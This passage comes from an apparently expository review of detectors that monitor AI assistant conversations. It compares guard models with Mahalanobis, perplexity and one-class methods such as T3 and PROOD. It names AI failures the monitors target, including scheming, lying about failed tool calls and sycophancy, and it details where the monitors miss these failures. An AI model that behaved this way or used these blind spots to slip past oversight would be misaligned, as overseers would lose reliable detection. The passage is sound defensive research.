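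The gain also depends on the allowed false-alarm rate. At 0.5%, the Mahalanobis detector raises the reported average by only about one point (33.7% to 34.9%), but at 2% it raises the average by about twelve points (44.1% to 56.3%).

The obvious alternative is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues retrained the Gemma 2 9B guard seven times, each time adding six of the test sets and testing on the one left out. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls, far above what any detector achieved, but only to 1.9% on insecure code. Some of the improvement comes from similarity between test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. To check whether variety also helped, they compared each retrained guard with six guards, each trained on one extra set, counting a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Variety clearly helped on scheming and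 hidden tool calls but hardly at all on sycophancy. The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety, because the six guards may together raise up to six times as many false alarms.

### Why the two detectors catch different failures

The extravagant praise in a sycophantic reply makes many of its tokens surprising, which raises its perplexity. When an assistant lies about a failed function call, only a few tokens are unusual, so they have little effect on the average over the whole conversation.

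Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near that line, while tool and code failures lay further from it. The researchers conclude that the Mahalanobis detector helps most with failures far from the line.

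That holds only for relative gains. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, but recall on sycophancy rose by about twice as many points, from 55.7% to 62.2%. The plot shows which conversations look unusual in two directions, but not why the monitor still misses 97% of the insecure code.

### Larger models and prompted judges

The guard's average recall was 29.3%, 32.0% and 36.0% with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Adding both detectors raised it to 36.7%, 38.8% and 43.5%. The smallest model with detectors therefore had slightly higher average recall than the largest without them, although it caught fewer of the familiar harms (84.2% against 88.6%).

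The Gemma 2 results don't follow the same trend. With both detectors, average recall was 34.8% at 2 billion parameters, 45.7% at 9 billion and 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. The weighting rule may also be responsible. The 27B guard already caught 92.6% of familiar harms, and if even a small λ lowered that figure, the rule would have given the detectors almost no influence. Adding perplexity changed the guard's score by no more than two points on every test set, which fits this explanation.

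Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on general instructions, gave them a written set of rules and asked them to rate each conversation's compliance from 0 to 100. A second prompt asked how certain the model was. On Gemma 2 9B, the compliance ratings alone averaged 18.2% recall and the certainty scores 10.3%. On the other five models, the compliance ratings caught nothing. The models occasionally gave very bad ratings to safe conversations, and if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no cutoff can flag anything while keeping false positives within the 1% budget. Adding the certainty score to the Gemma guard still raised the guard's average recall to 41.2%. These models had no safety training, so the result is weak evidence about commercial guard models that reason before giving a verdict.

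### New but harmless conversations

To measure how often a monitor flags harmless conversations for being unfamiliar, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili:

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With certainty score | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
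| With Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples in the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it responds far more strongly to a change of language than to insecure code. If 200 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations were in Swahili and all were safe, it would flag about 197 of them, about twice the 98 false alarms it would raise on the other 9,800.

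Adding 20 translated examples to the detector's reference set almost removed the problem. So few examples can have this effect because the squared Mahalanobis distance divides by the reference variance. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations with a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean in that direction. Their squared distance is 10²/0.01 = 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance to about 0.01 + (20/40,000) × 10² = 0.06, which reduces the squared distance to 1,667. In a set of this size, 20 examples limit a group's squared distance in that direction to about 2,000, however far away the group lies.

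A Swahili conversation with a dangerous reply would also move closer to the reference set, leaving only the guard model to catch it. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so nobody knows how many the updated monitor would miss. The unchanged recall of 44.8% comes from test sets that are overwhelmingly in English.

Swahili is also an easy kind of novelty to fix, because all the conversations differ from the reference set in the same way. Harmless novelty at the bank would be more varied, such as pasted letters, questions about a new card and messages in verse. Each kind would need its own examples, and staff would have to read them first, because any harmful conversation added by mistake would make the detector accept similar ones. The bank would also have to reset the cutoff after each update, because every score would change.

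### Modelling only safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) drop the guard model altogether. In *Trust The Typical*, they argue that harmful prompts are unusual enough for a detector trained only on safe prompts to catch them. Their system, T3, embeds each prompt with three general-purpose text encoders and computes four features for each encoder. For the first two, T3 draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, extending to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, then checks whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt, extending to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test, then checks whether the ball contains any reference prompts and what share of them. A one-class model fitted to the 12 features of safe prompts gives the final score.

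The results vary with how the test separates safe from harmful text. These are for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine:

| Harmful text | Safe text | AUROC | Harmful text missed when T3 accepts 95% of safe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | Mixed instructions | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | Mixed instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | OR-Bench, harmless prompts on touchy subjects | 0.934 | 25.2% |
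| XSTest, plainly worded harmful prompts | Mixed instructions | 0.580 | 87.6% |
| HH-RLHF, replies people rejected | HH-RLHF, replies people preferred | About 0.5 | Not reported |

Ganguly and colleagues define the error in the last column the other way round, as the share of safe prompts flagged. But one of their tests used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its reported error of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts and no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The OR-Bench figures also fit its 600 toxic prompts and not its 1,500 safe ones.

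The best result comes from separating tweets from instructions to an assistant, so T3 could succeed there by recognising tweets. On XSTest, where harmful prompts look like ordinary questions, T3 does little better than guessing, while the guard model DuoGuard reaches 0.842. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the failure on HH-RLHF to the preferred replies, many of which contain toxic text. OR-Bench is the fairest test of harm detection because its safe and harmful prompts both touch on sensitive subjects, though T3 learned from 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts.

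The multilingual test of T3 has the same weakness. T3 kept an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the safe prompts came from a single general collection, with no matching harmless set for each language. The Swahili result suggests that some of those detections may be responses to the language rather than to toxicity.

T3's score for a prompt also depends on the other prompts in the batch. In a batch of a thousand hateful tweets, each tweet's nearest neighbours are other tweets, so its ball is small and contains no reference prompts. If a single hateful tweet is scored with a thousand ordinary requests, its neighbours are all ordinary requests, so its ball is wide and contains about as many reference prompts as theirs do. The batch-based features would barely distinguish it from them. Removing those features raised the error on four test sets from at most 1.6% to between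 21% and 35%. The higher figures are a better guide to how T3 would perform in a system that checks messages as they arrive.

More recent work applies the same idea to an assistant's own hidden states. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe data from six instruction-tuned models. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, plain Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs from 0.843 to 0.914. Their method converts hidden states into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, groups safe examples into clusters, and measures distance using only the features that safe text activates most often. It reached 0.856 to 0.937, while a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993.

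### Reading the reply as well

A prompt alone can be ambiguous. "How can I kill a child" may be a threat or a question about a child process in an operating system, and the assistant's reply usually settles which. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, scores the prompt and reply together:

1. Choose a label for what to catch, such as "harmful or illegal".
2. Have a language model write 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, each containing a random common word for variety.
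3. Generate a reply to each prompt, embed prompt and reply separately, and join the two vectors into one, Z.
4. Fit one Gaussian to the matching examples and another to the rest.
5. Score a new conversation by log [p_match(Z) / p_other(Z)].

With so few examples, using a full covariance matrix gave an F1 score of 0 on all three benchmarks (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score). PROOD instead keeps only each coordinate's variance and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and reply.

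PROOD's F1 on AdvBench was 0.934, against 0.871 for the best competing method. Its average F1 over the categories of OR-Bench was 0.927, against 0.911 for GPT-4. On TrustLLM, its F1 was 0.987. The OOD prompts there are harmless, but the model can't answer them because it lacks the tools they need, such as access to live weather data.

Despite its name, PROOD is closer to a guard model trained on generated examples than to a detector of unfamiliar text. It needs a predefined label, which Tint lists as a limitation, so it cannot score a kind of failure that nobody has named. On AdvBench, the harmful and ordinary prompts come from different datasets, as in most of T3's tests. OR-Bench separates harm from subject matter better, but there PROOD used the benchmark's own categories as its labels.

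The reply may also make the task too easy, because refusing a harmful request is an obvious clue, and the harm has already been avoided. Tint doesn't separate refusals from replies that complied, which a monitor most needs to catch.
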